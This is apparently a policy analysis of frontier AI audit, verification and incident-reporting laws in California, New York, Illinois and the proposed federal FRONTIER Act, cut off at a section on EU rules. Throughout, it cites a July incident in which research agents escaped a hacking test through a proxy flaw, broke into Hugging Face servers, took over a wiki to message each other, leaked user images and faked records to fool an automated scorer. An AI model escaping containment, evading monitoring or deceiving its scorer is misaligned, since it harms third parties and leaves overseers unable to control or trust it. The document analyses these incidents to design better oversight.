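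## State laws in California, New York and Illinois

Illinois is the first US state to require AI developers to hire outside auditors. Governor JB Pritzker signed the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) on 6 July 2026, five days before OpenAI's agents ran their first commands on Hugging Face's servers. Earlier laws in California and New York require the largest developers to publish information about their safety work, but not to hire anyone to check it. None of the three laws requires an outsider to test a model.

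### A shared template

California's law, SB 53, has been in force since January 2026. Illinois's law closely follows the definitions and thresholds in SB 53 and in New York's amended Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The heaviest duties in each state fall on a "large frontier developer", a company that has trained a model using more than 10^26 operations and that, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

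Such a company must publish a frontier AI framework and follow it. When it releases a model, it must publish a summary of its catastrophic risk assessment. It must also report critical safety incidents to the state. Illinois defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The harm must come from the model helping someone make a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control.

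The laws differ most in how they treat outsiders.

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside tests of the model | Developer discloses how far outsiders were involved | Developer describes how it uses outsiders | Developer does both |
| Outside audit of the developer | None | None | Every year from 2028 |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
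| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; framework and audit duties from January 2028 |

In California, a developer can comply by reporting that no outside evaluator was involved. New York also lets developers decide whether to use one, and its law doesn't require the evaluator to be thorough.

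### A year of disclosure in California

SB 53 follows an approach that *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) called "trust but verify". Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) explain the reasoning in the Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify*. AI changes so fast that early rules may lock in bad policy, while waiting may leave people exposed to serious harm. SB 53 is therefore meant to produce evidence for better rules later. It relies on companies to design their own precautions and disclose the evidence for them, and gives government bodies a role in checking those disclosures.

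The checking is the less developed half. Singer and colleagues call the law a critical first step, but conclude that California needs to strengthen its capacity for evaluation and make sure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents. (One of the writers has since joined Anthropic, and one of their advisers has joined OpenAI.)

Disclosure has helped catch missing documents. In September 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released new models without publishing risk assessments it had committed to, including one on loss of control (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). The group could check OpenAI's conduct against its commitment only because the commitment was public.

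Outsiders have a much harder time telling whether a published document is accurate. Only METR's invited review revealed the difference between Anthropic's public and private estimates of how much AI had sped up its research, and SB 53 doesn't entitle any outside evaluator to that kind of access.

The incident reporting rules also have a gap. In Illinois, which uses the same template, losing control of a model counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury, and the Hugging Face intrusion caused neither. A model deceiving its developer to evade monitoring can also count, but only if the deception shows a materially higher catastrophic risk and the developer wasn't running a test designed to provoke it. OpenAI's agents did fake some of their records, but apparently to fool the automated scorer, so OpenAI could argue that it had nothing to report.

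California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 18 September, asked officials to consider requiring companies to also report "a range of loss-of-control incidents", including the kind that large developers had recently disclosed.

### What the Illinois auditor checks

From 1 January 2028, a large developer in Illinois must hire a third party every year to audit its compliance with section 10 of the Act, which contains the rules on frameworks, release reports and public statements about risk. The audit covers the company's conduct. The law doesn't require anyone to attack the model, measure its hacking ability or try to get past its safeguards, so a company could pass without any outsider having tested its model.

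The audit can still make outside testing compulsory for a developer that has promised it. If a company's framework states that an independent team will spend four weeks attacking each new model before release, the auditor has to check whether this happened, and the attorney general can seek a penalty if the company skipped it. But the auditor will find very little to fault if the framework promises only to consult outside experts where appropriate. The Act requires the framework to describe the company's approach to using third parties but sets no minimum for their use.

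The auditor's report must state whether the developer substantially complied, explain any material deviations and recommend improvements. It must also assess the company's internal controls, including whether the senior staff responsible for them have real authority. This assessment is probably the most useful part for preventing another incident like the one in July. At OpenAI it was apparently unclear who could stop or restart a test, and a competent auditor might have noticed that beforehand. An annual audit cannot replace live monitoring, though, because the agents took only three days to get from the open internet to Hugging Face's servers.

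The Act also covers models that a company never releases. The framework must address the risks of using models internally, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. The developer must send the state's emergency management agency a summary of any assessment of those risks, either every three months or on another reasonable schedule the developer chooses. These provisions would have covered OpenAI's research model if it met the threshold for computing power.

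The text of the Act requires a narrower audit than Cooley describes, which would cover compliance with the whole Act. The duties to report incidents and protect whistleblowers are in sections the audit does not cover. An auditor would look at incident reporting only indirectly, through the framework, which must explain how the company identifies and responds to incidents.

### Who may audit, and who sees the report

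The developer chooses the auditor and pays for the audit, but it can't make the fee depend on the result. Neither may have a financial interest in the other. The auditor must be competent, which includes having experience employing or contracting people with technical expertise in frontier model safety.

These conditions exclude the worst conflicts but leave the developer with a lot of influence. No state body accredits auditors, and a developer that dislikes one year's report can hire a different auditor for the next. The Act doesn't define "financial interest". The term clearly covers an auditor that owns shares in the developer, but it is debatable whether it covers a large commercial partner, such as Accenture in Anthropic's case.

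Auditors have a right to all the materials they reasonably need, including unredacted versions of what the company has published. This puts them in a stronger position than METR, which could see only what Anthropic agreed to show it. The company can restrict auditors' notes and require them to read sensitive material on its premises.

Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the emergency management agency and the attorney general. It may remove only what is necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. Where possible, it must describe what it removed and why.

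The attorney general and the agency can request the report, but the Act entitles them only to a redacted version. It also exempts unredacted audit reports in the state's possession from public-records requests, so legislators evidently expected officials to obtain some, even though they didn't give officials a clear power to demand them. The auditor can check whether the company's earlier redactions were justified, but the company redacts the audit report after the auditor has finished. Anthropic's November redactions were a larger version of this problem, because nobody outside the company could overrule them.

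A developer that fails to get an audit, breaks its own framework or makes a misleading statement about its compliance faces a penalty, which the Act caps at $1 million the first time and $3 million each time after that. Only the attorney general can sue. For a company just over the revenue threshold, $1 million is about 0.2% of annual revenue, and for the largest developers it would be negligible.

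A critical audit may give the attorney general evidence of a violation, though it is not a violation in itself. Cooley warns that audit reports could become "roadmaps for regulators". A cautious company therefore has a reason to promise less in its framework, which would make the audit easier to pass and less useful. This may help explain why the industry found the bill acceptable. The Daily Herald reported that OpenAI and Anthropic both supported it.

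### The proposal to add verification in New York

New York also makes it a violation for developers to break their own frameworks, which gives them the same incentive to write undemanding ones. Josephine Schwab, a researcher on AI governance, makes this a central criticism in *The RAISE Act Still Lacks A Meaningful Third-Party Assessment Regime*. A developer with an undemanding framework can easily obey the law while offering no real assurance of safety. Schwab compares this to how American aviation regulators let Boeing's employees certify its aircraft. Commercial pressure contributed to poor scrutiny of the 737 MAX's control system, and 346 people died in two crashes.

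Schwab wants outsiders to do four things:

- Check that the developer follows its framework.
- Repeat the developer's tests of what the model can do.
- Attack the safeguards to see whether they hold.
- Judge whether the framework is good enough in the first place.

Only the first is the kind of audit that Illinois requires. The second and third are tests of the model. Schwab considers the fourth perhaps the most important but also the hardest to put into practice, because no authoritative standard exists. Schwab proposes that the legislature create the duty now and that regulators write minimum criteria later. Some assessments would take place before training, when a developer can still avoid a risk instead of having to detect it.

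The aviation comparison supports independent checking better than it supports this particular list. AI evaluators lack the agreed tests and decades of crash data that aircraft inspectors have, so a duty to judge whether a framework is adequate could subject a developer to one auditor's opinion. The middle two items are more practical, since evaluators already do both under voluntary agreements.

A New York bill would have met some of these demands. Senator Andrew Gounardes introduced *S. 10373* (2026) in the State Senate on 15 May. Every year, a large developer would have to hire a third-party verifier to report on whether the developer had followed its framework, where the framework was too vague to check, whether the developer's redactions were lawful, and whether its statements to the public and officials conflicted with the verifier's findings.

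The last of these could have been valuable, because a verifier under the bill would have had to look for differences like the one between Anthropic's public and private estimates. The question about vagueness would also have made it slightly harder for a company to pass by making only vague promises, although the verifier could only have pointed out the vagueness, not required a change.

S. 10373 has stricter rules on verifiers than the Illinois Act. Until the end of 2028, developers could choose any verifier that has no financial stake in them. After that, they could use only verifiers accredited by the state office that administers the RAISE Act. The office could withdraw accreditation and temporarily bar a verifier's staff from taking jobs with developers. The office and the attorney general could read the unredacted report on request. The verifier, rather than the developer, would write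 and publish the summary within 60 days.

But the bill would not require anyone to test a model. It would also exempt the full report from public-records requests, so the public would depend on the summary.

The bill had not become law by July 2026, when Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) found no equivalent of the Illinois audit in New York or California. If it does not pass before New York's two-year legislative session ends with 2026, it will lapse, and a sponsor would have to reintroduce it in January 2027.

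### California's auditing laws of 2026

California Governor Gavin Newsom signed two bills on AI auditing on 9 September 2026. SB 813 sets up a system for designating independent verification organisations (IVOs), private bodies qualified to assess the safety of AI models and systems. AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors. According to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026), the registry must exist by 1 January 2029, and from then on unregistered people may not carry out audits covered by the law.

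California's new laws regulate who may audit, but they don't require a frontier developer to hire one of these bodies. The CBS News headline, *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*, therefore overstates them. Xinhua reports that both laws define a covered audit as an assessment of the internal controls, processes or systems needed to comply with state law. Such an audit again concerns the company's conduct, though an IVO may also assess the models themselves.

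California's plan to license auditors before anyone has to use them makes some sense. Illinois has required audits first, so in 2028 its developers will have to find auditors in a field with no accreditation and few experienced people. The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, objected that California was creating its own auditing regime while national and international standards were still developing. A developer that works in every state could indeed face several overlapping audits. OpenAI supported both bills.

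In a September order, Newsom brought forward the work on SB 813, setting a deadline of 1 May 2027 for the IVO application rules. He also asked for advice on requiring large developers to host IVOs in their laboratories for periodic audits and evaluations, and on having IVOs verify the documents that SB 53 requires.

In November, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) announced recommendations that the state set its own baseline standards and require independent testing and verification throughout training, development and deployment. This would go well beyond Illinois's law, because it includes tests of the model and because a company couldn't pass merely by following weak rules of its own.

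On 7 December, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote AB 1405, introduced AB 1, a bill to put much of this into law. Mowshowitz (2026), in *RTFB*, summarises it as SB 53 with embedded evaluators and real enforcement. The bill still has to pass the legislature, and a draft federal law could override parts of it, according to Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026).

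### Two developers near the revenue line

Two hypothetical companies, A and B, have each trained a model using 2 × 10^26 operations. In 2027, Company A had revenue of $510 million and Company B had $490 million. Both operate in all three states and plan to release a new model in 2028.

| State | Company A ($510 million) | Company B ($490 million) |
|---|---|---|
| California | Framework; release report with risk assessments and outsiders' involvement; incident reports; whistleblower protections | Basic release report; incident reports; whistleblower protections |
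| New York | Framework; release report with risk assessments; incident reports; registration and a share of the regulator's costs | Basic release report; incident reports |
| Illinois | Everything in the two rows above, plus a yearly audit | Basic release report; incident reports; whistleblower protections |

Company B's basic report contains very little about safety. In Illinois it consists of the company's website, a way to contact it, the release date, the languages and types of output the model supports, its intended uses, and any restrictions on them. Company B doesn't have to publish a risk assessment or state whether an outsider has tested the model. It also has little to fear if it breaks these rules, since the Act's civil penalties for reporting failures and false statements apply only to large developers. (The state's Whistleblower Act separately protects employees from retaliation.)

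If Company A first passed $500 million in 2027, it becomes a large developer on 1 January 2028. Its framework is due immediately, but its audit duty starts 90 days later, on 31 March. It must also file a disclosure statement naming its main owners and pay its share of the cost of administering the Act. The fine for not filing is $1,000 a day.

The $20 million difference in revenue therefore determines whether the company must have an independent audit. If Company B belonged to a larger group, the group's revenue would count too, so a large technology company can't avoid the audit by putting its AI laboratory in a small subsidiary.

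### Capable models below the thresholds

Company B's model may be just as dangerous as Company A's. A third company could train an equally capable model with 9 × 10^25 operations and fall outside all three laws. Developers keep finding ways to get more from the same amount of computing, and a small model can acquire some of a large model's abilities by training on its output. A threshold fixed in 2025 is therefore likely to miss a growing number of dangerous models each year.

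Newsom made a related objection when he vetoed a broader California bill in 2024. According to Xinhua, he thought the bill imposed strict standards based on a model's size without adequately considering whether the model was used in a high-risk setting. He later signed SB 53, which also uses size but imposes lighter duties, so a poorly chosen threshold does less harm.

The usual reply is that a developer can estimate before training how much computing a model will need, but can't know what the model will be able to do until somebody tests it. A law that covered only dangerous models would first have to make every developer test for danger. The largest models also tend to gain new abilities first, so evidence about them gives some warning of what smaller models will be able to do a year or two later.

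This is a good defence of a computing-power threshold, provided that legislators keep lowering it. Mowshowitz reports that AB 1 would cut it to 10^25, which would easily cover the third company. The same argument is a poor defence of the revenue threshold. A company with high revenue can afford an audit, but so can a startup with billions of dollars from investors and nothing yet on sale, and that startup may be training a very capable model. Spending on computing would be a better measure.

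OpenAI has asked Congress for "mandatory, capability-based" rules instead. A state could use both capability tests and computing thresholds. It could require a short, standard test of every model above a fairly low computing threshold, and require the full audit only for developers whose models did well on the test. The test would cost Company B far less than an audit, and the state would at least find out whether Company B's model could break into a network.

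## Federal proposals for licensed verifiers and government testing

Congress could replace much of this state legislation with a single national scheme. On 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed its role in the Hugging Face intrusion, Representatives Jay Obernolte (Republican, California) and Lori Trahan (Democrat, Massachusetts) introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (2026). The bill, H.R. 9925, would require the largest developers to hire licensed verifiers, which are private bodies that the government approves and can put out of business. Several senators would rather give the government a larger role in testing.

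The sponsors took the bill from a longer draft. In June they had released the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a 269-page discussion draft that also covered AI's effects on workers and the sharing of information about cyber threats, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). *Congress moves at tech pace*, an approving commentary, calls the July bill the draft's "frontier-oversight core" and describes the seven weeks from draft to bill as fast for Congress.

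### Three sizes of developer

The FRONTIER Act covers companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations. Their duties grow with their revenue and their spending on AI, both counted over the preceding 36 months.

| Developer | Revenue and AI spending over 36 months | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier | Any | Report on each new model; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
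| Large | Over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in spending | The above, plus a published framework, a yearly outside audit and regular summaries of the risks from internal use |
| Very large | Over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending | The above, plus continuing assessment by a licensed verifier |

The federal bill counts spending as well as revenue, which fixes part of the problem with the states' revenue threshold. A developer with annual revenue of $490 million is exempt from the Illinois audit, but it would need an audit under the federal bill if it had spent $1 billion on AI in three years. However, the bill covers only developers that pass both thresholds, so a startup that had spent $8 billion of its investors' money and earned $40 million would need neither a framework nor an audit, however capable its model.

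A new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, would review the thresholds at least every two years and could raise but not lower them. The bill requires the Under Secretary to consider advances in algorithmic efficiency, which is odd because such advances are a reason to lower the computing threshold, and only Congress could do that.

The yearly audit is close to the one in Illinois, including its limits on financial ties and fees. But developers would have less room to write a weak framework, because the Under Secretary would set minimum requirements within 180 days. The bill also handles redactions better. A developer that removes something from a published report must send the Under Secretary the full version. (Another clause entitles officials only to the redacted audit report, so the drafters still have to settle which rule applies.)

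Penalties could reach $1 million per violation, and each day counts as a separate violation. A company that only just qualified as very large would have revenue of about $4.6 million a day, so the maximum penalty would take more than a fifth of its revenue while the violation lasted. The penalty would be a much smaller share of revenue for the largest developers.

### How a verifier wins a licence

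No US state yet requires anyone to assess whether an AI developer's precautions are good enough. A licensed verifier would do this, whereas an auditor checks whether the developer followed its precautions.

The bill's standard is "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", which a developer meets if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose a model is expected to bring $200 billion in benefits and has a 1% chance of causing a $1 trillion disaster. The expected loss is $10 billion, so the model passes. A model with the same risk but only $5 billion in expected benefits fails. The standard allows more valuable models to pose greater risks. It also requires the verifier to forecast benefits, which AI evaluators have little experience doing, and the developer has an incentive to supply optimistic figures.

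An applicant for a licence submits a plan to the Under Secretary. The plan must describe the applicant's methods and benchmarks, how the applicant will prescribe fixes and check them, how it will keep up with new technology, which subcontractors it will use, and its staff's qualifications. To grant the licence, the Under Secretary must find every element adequate, and can consult expert panels on particular risks.

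The applicant must also have "demonstrated its independence from the artificial intelligence industry". The bill leaves the details to regulations, which must cover conflicts of interest, disclosure of funding and revenue, and the verifier's checks on its own staff and leaders. But the developer chooses and hires its verifier. Representative Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican and cosponsor, says the bill is aimed at only "the handful of companies" building the most powerful models, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). A specialised verifier could therefore draw nearly all its income from the companies it judges.

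A strict reading of the independence test might exclude every such firm, while a loose one might admit Accenture, which is both Anthropic's paid evaluator and a major commercial partner. METR would fare better on financial independence but would have to explain its staff's friendships. The Government Accountability Office would report each year on how independent the verifiers were and whether there were enough of them.

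### How a verifier loses it

The Under Secretary would have to revoke a verifier's licence if the verifier submitted a misleading plan, seriously departed from its plan, lost its independence, breached its duties under the Act, or let its methods become obsolete. Revocation would also be required if a model the verifier had passed failed to meet the standard, which is the most demanding of the grounds.

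A verifier can defend itself against that charge only by showing that it reported the weakness and recommended an adequate fix, and that the developer's failure to make the fix was to blame. For example, a verifier reports in March that nobody watches a developer's hacking tests at night, and recommends live monitoring. The developer does nothing, and in June an agent escapes, showing that the safeguards were inadequate. The verifier keeps its licence if live monitoring would have been enough, but would lose it if it had never noticed the gap.

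There is no exception for a careful verifier that missed something nobody knew about, such as the software flaws that OpenAI's agents used in July. This gives verifiers a strong reason to look hard, but also a reason to protect themselves by recommending every fix they can think of, which could make the important ones easy to miss. If only two or three firms hold licences, the Under Secretary may hesitate to revoke one, because that firm's clients could be left without a verifier.

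In return, the bill protects verifiers from lawsuits over catastrophes involving models they assessed. A victim could sue a verifier only over death or serious physical injury, and would have to prove wilful misconduct by clear and convincing evidence. Victims could still sue the developer, which gets no such immunity. The verifier's protection also seems to cover only catastrophic harm. If a verifier's test let an agent get into a third party's server and cause $2 million of damage, the verifier could apparently be sued in the ordinary way.

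### What a verifier could see and demand

Verifiers would have much better access than METR has had. A very large developer would have to give its verifier unredacted records, staff interviews and access to systems on request, and the verifier would have to report any significant limits on what it saw. The assessment would cover models used only inside the company, including research models like OpenAI's.

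The verifier would report at least every six months, to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time. The developer would then publish a summary and a redacted copy. If federal or participating state officials thought the developer had removed too much, they could ask the Under Secretary to rule on the redactions, a power nobody had over Anthropic's redactions in November. The Under Secretary could read the full text before deciding.

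The bill does not expressly require a verifier to attack a model. A verifier could include red-teaming in its plan, and the Under Secretary could make it a minimum requirement for all assessments. But a verifier might also meet the bill's requirements by studying the developer's own test results.

A verifier's recommendations also have limited force. The developer has 14 days to describe what it has done or intends to do about them, and the verifier then gives an opinion on whether that is adequate. A developer can be punished for failing to respond, but the bill does not list ignoring the advice as a punishable violation. It leaves the question of when a fix becomes compulsory to regulations.

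If the verifier found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary could then suspend the model's development, release or internal use for up to 45 days, and afterwards issue renewable 90-day orders. Violations could cost $10 million a day, and wilful ones could bring up to ten years in prison.

These requirements could be slow to take effect. The duty to hire a verifier starts up to a year after the Under Secretary first licenses one that has room for a client, and it never starts if nobody qualifies.

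### The Hugging Face intrusion under the bill's definitions

Under the bill, frameworks and verifiers must address "catastrophic risk," and developers must report any "critical safety incident." The definitions of the two terms give different results when applied to OpenAI's July test.

The bill defines a catastrophic risk much as Illinois does, with the same thresholds of more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The risk must be foreseeable and must come from certain kinds of conduct by the model. OpenAI's agents engaged in two of these kinds of conduct when they carried out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight and evaded their developer's control, but the known harm was far below the thresholds. According to LawAI's *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, OpenAI later admitted that its agents also took over a German wiki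 to exchange messages, leaked the images of 53 ChatGPT users, and broke into a non-public Australian government Medicare portal. These incidents don't meet the thresholds either, because they were separate and the leak, though it affected more than 50 people, did not seriously injure them.

However, the definition also covers what could have happened. Many companies download models from Hugging Face, and an agent that had planted malicious code in popular ones might conceivably have caused $1 billion of damage. It is debatable whether OpenAI should have foreseen that. The answer matters because verifiers only have to assess a developer's precautions against catastrophic risks. If a hacking test doesn't create such a risk, the verifier has no duty to examine how the developer contains the test.

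The reporting rule is more useful. It recognises four kinds of incident.

| Critical safety incident | The July intrusion |
|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or changing or removing them | Not on what Hugging Face reported losing, which was private code and some customer data |
| Harm from a catastrophic risk | No, because the harm was too small |
| Loss of control of a frontier model | Very probably |
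| A model deceiving its developer to get round controls or monitoring | Doubtful |

Loss of control counts under the federal bill even if nobody is hurt, whereas Illinois requires death or bodily injury. The bill doesn't define "loss of control", but agents that leave their test environment and break into another company are a very clear example. OpenAI would have a weak argument that its unreleased research model falls outside the bill's definition of a foundation model, which must be "made available or used" in commerce. The bill repeatedly covers internal use, and GPT-5.6 Sol, which was on public sale, also took part in the incident.

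The rule on deception sensibly excludes evaluations "designed to elicit such behavior", because otherwise evaluators would have to report every successful test for deception. The exception wouldn't cover July's faked transcripts, because ExploitGym was designed to measure hacking. But the transcripts may still not be reportable, because the agents were apparently trying to fool an automated scorer, which may not count as a control or a monitor. The deception must also demonstrate a materially higher catastrophic risk.

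No similar exception applies to loss of control. Anthropic now asks testers to have models try to escape before a hazardous test begins. If a model escaped the inner environment into a second, sealed one, the developer might have to report a test that had worked as planned. The drafters should probably exclude escapes that testers planned and contained.

A developer must report within 72 hours of learning enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred. If that period had started on 20 July, when OpenAI linked its agents to the activity at Hugging Face, the report would have come after the company's public statement and added little. But OpenAI's staff had discovered around 5 July that agents had taken over an internal service. If that already counted as a loss of control, a report was due around 8 July, about three days before the agents ran their first commands on Hugging Face's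 servers.

The Under Secretary would have had to read the report and could have ordered a special assessment by a verifier. But only the Secretary could have stopped the tests, and only by finding an imminent catastrophic risk, to which the same thresholds of 50 people and $1 billion applied.

### The proposed containment rules

The bill's text is dated 22 July, the day after OpenAI's disclosure. Its list of subjects a framework must cover doesn't mention test environments. Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat and cosponsor, told a Washington event in August that the bill assumed companies would do a lot on containment, but that he hoped to add "explicit containment prescription guidelines", according to Defense One's *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* (2026). He was still asking for advice on how to write them. At the same event, Ian Reynolds of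 Hugging Face called for better standardised disclosure, which the bill's reporting rule would partly provide.

Prescriptive rules could easily fail to cover the next escape route. Spencer Fane's *When the Models Move Faster Than the Rules* describes how OpenAI's agents got out through an unknown flaw in a proxy that supplied software packages to the test environment. A rule against direct internet connections would not have covered that route. Subramanyam's amendment would be better if it specified the required result, such as that a run ends automatically when an agent contacts an unlisted address, and let the Under Secretary update the technical requirements every year.

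The amendment should also cover outside evaluators. Framework duties fall on developers, but Anthropic's models got out of an environment that Irregular had built, and the UK institute's agents used a connection that the institute had left open. The amendment could make developers responsible for containment wherever their unreleased models are tested, which is similar to what Anthropic already does by contract. Licensed verifiers would need the same rules for their own tests.

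### Federal pre-emption

For three years, the June draft would have pre-empted (overridden) state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models. The July bill is narrower in subject but has no end date. It would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning disclosure about catastrophic risk, outside audits and verification, or incident reporting.

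These are the main subjects of the laws in California, New York and Illinois. A state could argue that the duties in its existing law aren't "new", and the word is ambiguous enough for a court to agree. The sponsors seem to have intended otherwise, since a document from Trahan's office said the June draft would "federalize" the three states' frontier laws. California's AB 1, with its embedded evaluators, would almost certainly be barred.

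States would keep their generally applicable laws, along with their rules on how people use AI, child protection, and state government purchasing. California's suit against OpenAI under the state's unfair-competition and nuisance laws could therefore probably continue.

State attorneys general could opt in to receive incident reports and verifiers' findings, and could sue developers for penalties. But if the US Attorney General sued over the same violations, the state's case would have to wait. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* pointed out that a friendly administration could use a similar power in the June draft to take over a state's case and pursue it gently.

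The pre-emption section has no delayed start, but developers would have up to a year to publish a federal framework and hire an auditor. If the bill passed in this form, states might be unable to enforce their own framework and audit rules for months before the federal ones began. Congress could fix this by keeping state duties in force until the matching federal duties took effect.

### Supporters, opponents and progress

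The bill has support from both parties. Representatives Scott Peters, a California Democrat, and Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican, joined Trahan, Franklin and Subramanyam as original cosponsors. Obernolte argues that it would protect Americans from catastrophic risk while giving developers clear rules. Franklin argues that it would let smaller companies build products instead of dealing with red tape.

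The June draft's pre-emption of state laws drew the strongest opposition. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who heads the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), called it a "generational mistake" that would make federal law a ceiling on state rules instead of a floor. ARI had already bought advertisements in Massachusetts urging Trahan to oppose a ban on state AI laws. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI praised the draft's attention to catastrophic risk and loss of control but thought it offered too little protection to justify overriding the states.

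The July bill addresses part of this criticism by adding licensed verifiers and leaving more subjects to the states. But it also makes the override permanent, which is unlikely to satisfy critics of a three-year pause. The best argument for pre-emption is that overlapping audits would waste the time of the very few people qualified to do them. That is a good reason to let one audit satisfy several governments, but a weaker reason to forbid a state from requiring more.

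Progress has been slow since July. Subramanyam hoped for a September markup, the committee session where members amend a bill and vote on it. House committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). The FRONTIER Act had not become law by early December. If it hasn't passed when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

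In September, *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (Gold, 2026) described a bipartisan Senate bill as the most likely route to action in 2026, but reported that the negotiators were divided over how far to go. Their draft would give AI companies a duty of care, override state AI laws, and let the federal government block unsafe models, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026).

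### Testing by the government

The most direct proposal for government testing is an older bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced in September 2025. It would create an evaluation programme in the Energy Department, which has powerful computers and long experience of classified work because it runs the national nuclear weapons laboratories. The programme's red teams would attack models using methods at least as good as those expected from real attackers.

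Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations would have to take part and hand over what the department needed, which could include the model's weights and training data. A company that refused could not release its model and would face a fine of at least $1 million a day. The FRONTIER Act, by contrast, would cap fines for most violations at $1 million a day.

The Energy Department bill would ban the release of a model unless its developer took part in testing, but the model would not have to pass. The department would use the results to help it recommend a permanent system of oversight to Congress. Because the ban applies to release, it would not by itself have stopped OpenAI from testing a research model that it never meant to sell.

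Executive Order 14409, the only one of these schemes in force, makes testing voluntary, so a developer may refuse the government's request for up to 30 days' early access. The order doesn't set a public standard that a model must pass, and its tests concern hacking rather than whether a model stays within its instructions.

The government has gone further than asking for access. ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* reports that in June the administration effectively restricted the release of Anthropic's Mythos-class models and asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6 temporarily. It calls the result a de facto licensing scheme. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning policy institute, accepts that the executive branch needs the power to restrict models temporarily, but wants disclosure, access to the courts and perhaps a congressional override.

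The FRONTIER Act would supply some of those limits. Federal officials, including the president, could restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk only through the act's emergency orders. The Secretary would have to notify Congress within three days and give the developer a hearing if it requested one. But courts could not review a provisional order until a final one replaced it, except on constitutional grounds, so a developer could lose up to 45 days of sales without a judge reviewing the evidence.

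Others want to make testing before release compulsory. ARI would require testers to red-team every frontier model before public release and keep evaluating it afterwards. If a model had dangerous abilities, the developer would need adequate safeguards before releasing it. In October Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, proposed that NIST set standards for frontier models and that government and outside groups test them continuously. Independent auditors would check compliance. Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026) reports that her six-point plan has no legislative text yet and leaves penalties to be negotiated later, but expressly covers agents that escape from test environments.

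### Competing verifiers or one government tester

Private verifiers can pay enough to attract scarce specialists, and several firms using different methods may find flaws that a single tester would miss. But verifiers could compete by being lenient, because nothing in the FRONTIER Act's text prevents a developer from changing verifiers after a harsh report.

The threat of losing a licence is meant to prevent this, but it has to be credible. Suppose a verifier earns $20 million a year from each of five developers, and a harsh report has an even chance of losing it one client. A harsh report then costs it $10 million on average. A lenient report risks the licence and the whole $100 million, so it is the more profitable choice unless the chance of revocation is above 10%. Catastrophes are rare, and a weak assessment may go unnoticed for years, so the Under Secretary would have to repeat some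 of the verifiers' work to make the threat credible. The bill allows this through special assessments, but another private verifier would carry them out. Having the Under Secretary assign verifiers to developers would help more, because a verifier would then lose no business by writing a harsh report.

A government tester doesn't need to please clients, and it can use classified knowledge about weapons. But developers would depend on one institution's methods, speed and honesty. That dependence is a concern with the present US testing centre, which is small and no longer publishes its research. An administration could also use test results to favour one company over another, and outsiders would struggle to prove it if the tests were secret.

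An aide to Cantwell's committee suggested dividing the work by subject. Government experts would test whether a model can help someone design a biological or nuclear weapon, while outside groups might be better at testing whether agents deceive their operators or escape. ARI would have the government do the work first, since there isn't yet a working market for private assurance, and gradually hand it over to firms it had approved while keeping the power to step in.

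ARI's sequence makes more sense than starting with private verifiers. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Under Secretary has to judge whether every part of a verifier's plan is adequate and notice when the verifier's methods go out of date. That takes people who could run the tests themselves, and a government that has never run them will have trouble finding or keeping those people.

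## European rules for testing AI models and banks

The European Union already has a law of the kind that Congress is debating. Its AI Act requires developers to attack their own most advanced models to find dangers, and since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has had the power to examine those models itself. A separate EU law requires large banks to let professional hackers attack their live systems under a public authority's supervision. The bank rules also cover how to get permission before a test involves another company's computers, which the AI Act largely doesn't address.

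### What the AI Act requires

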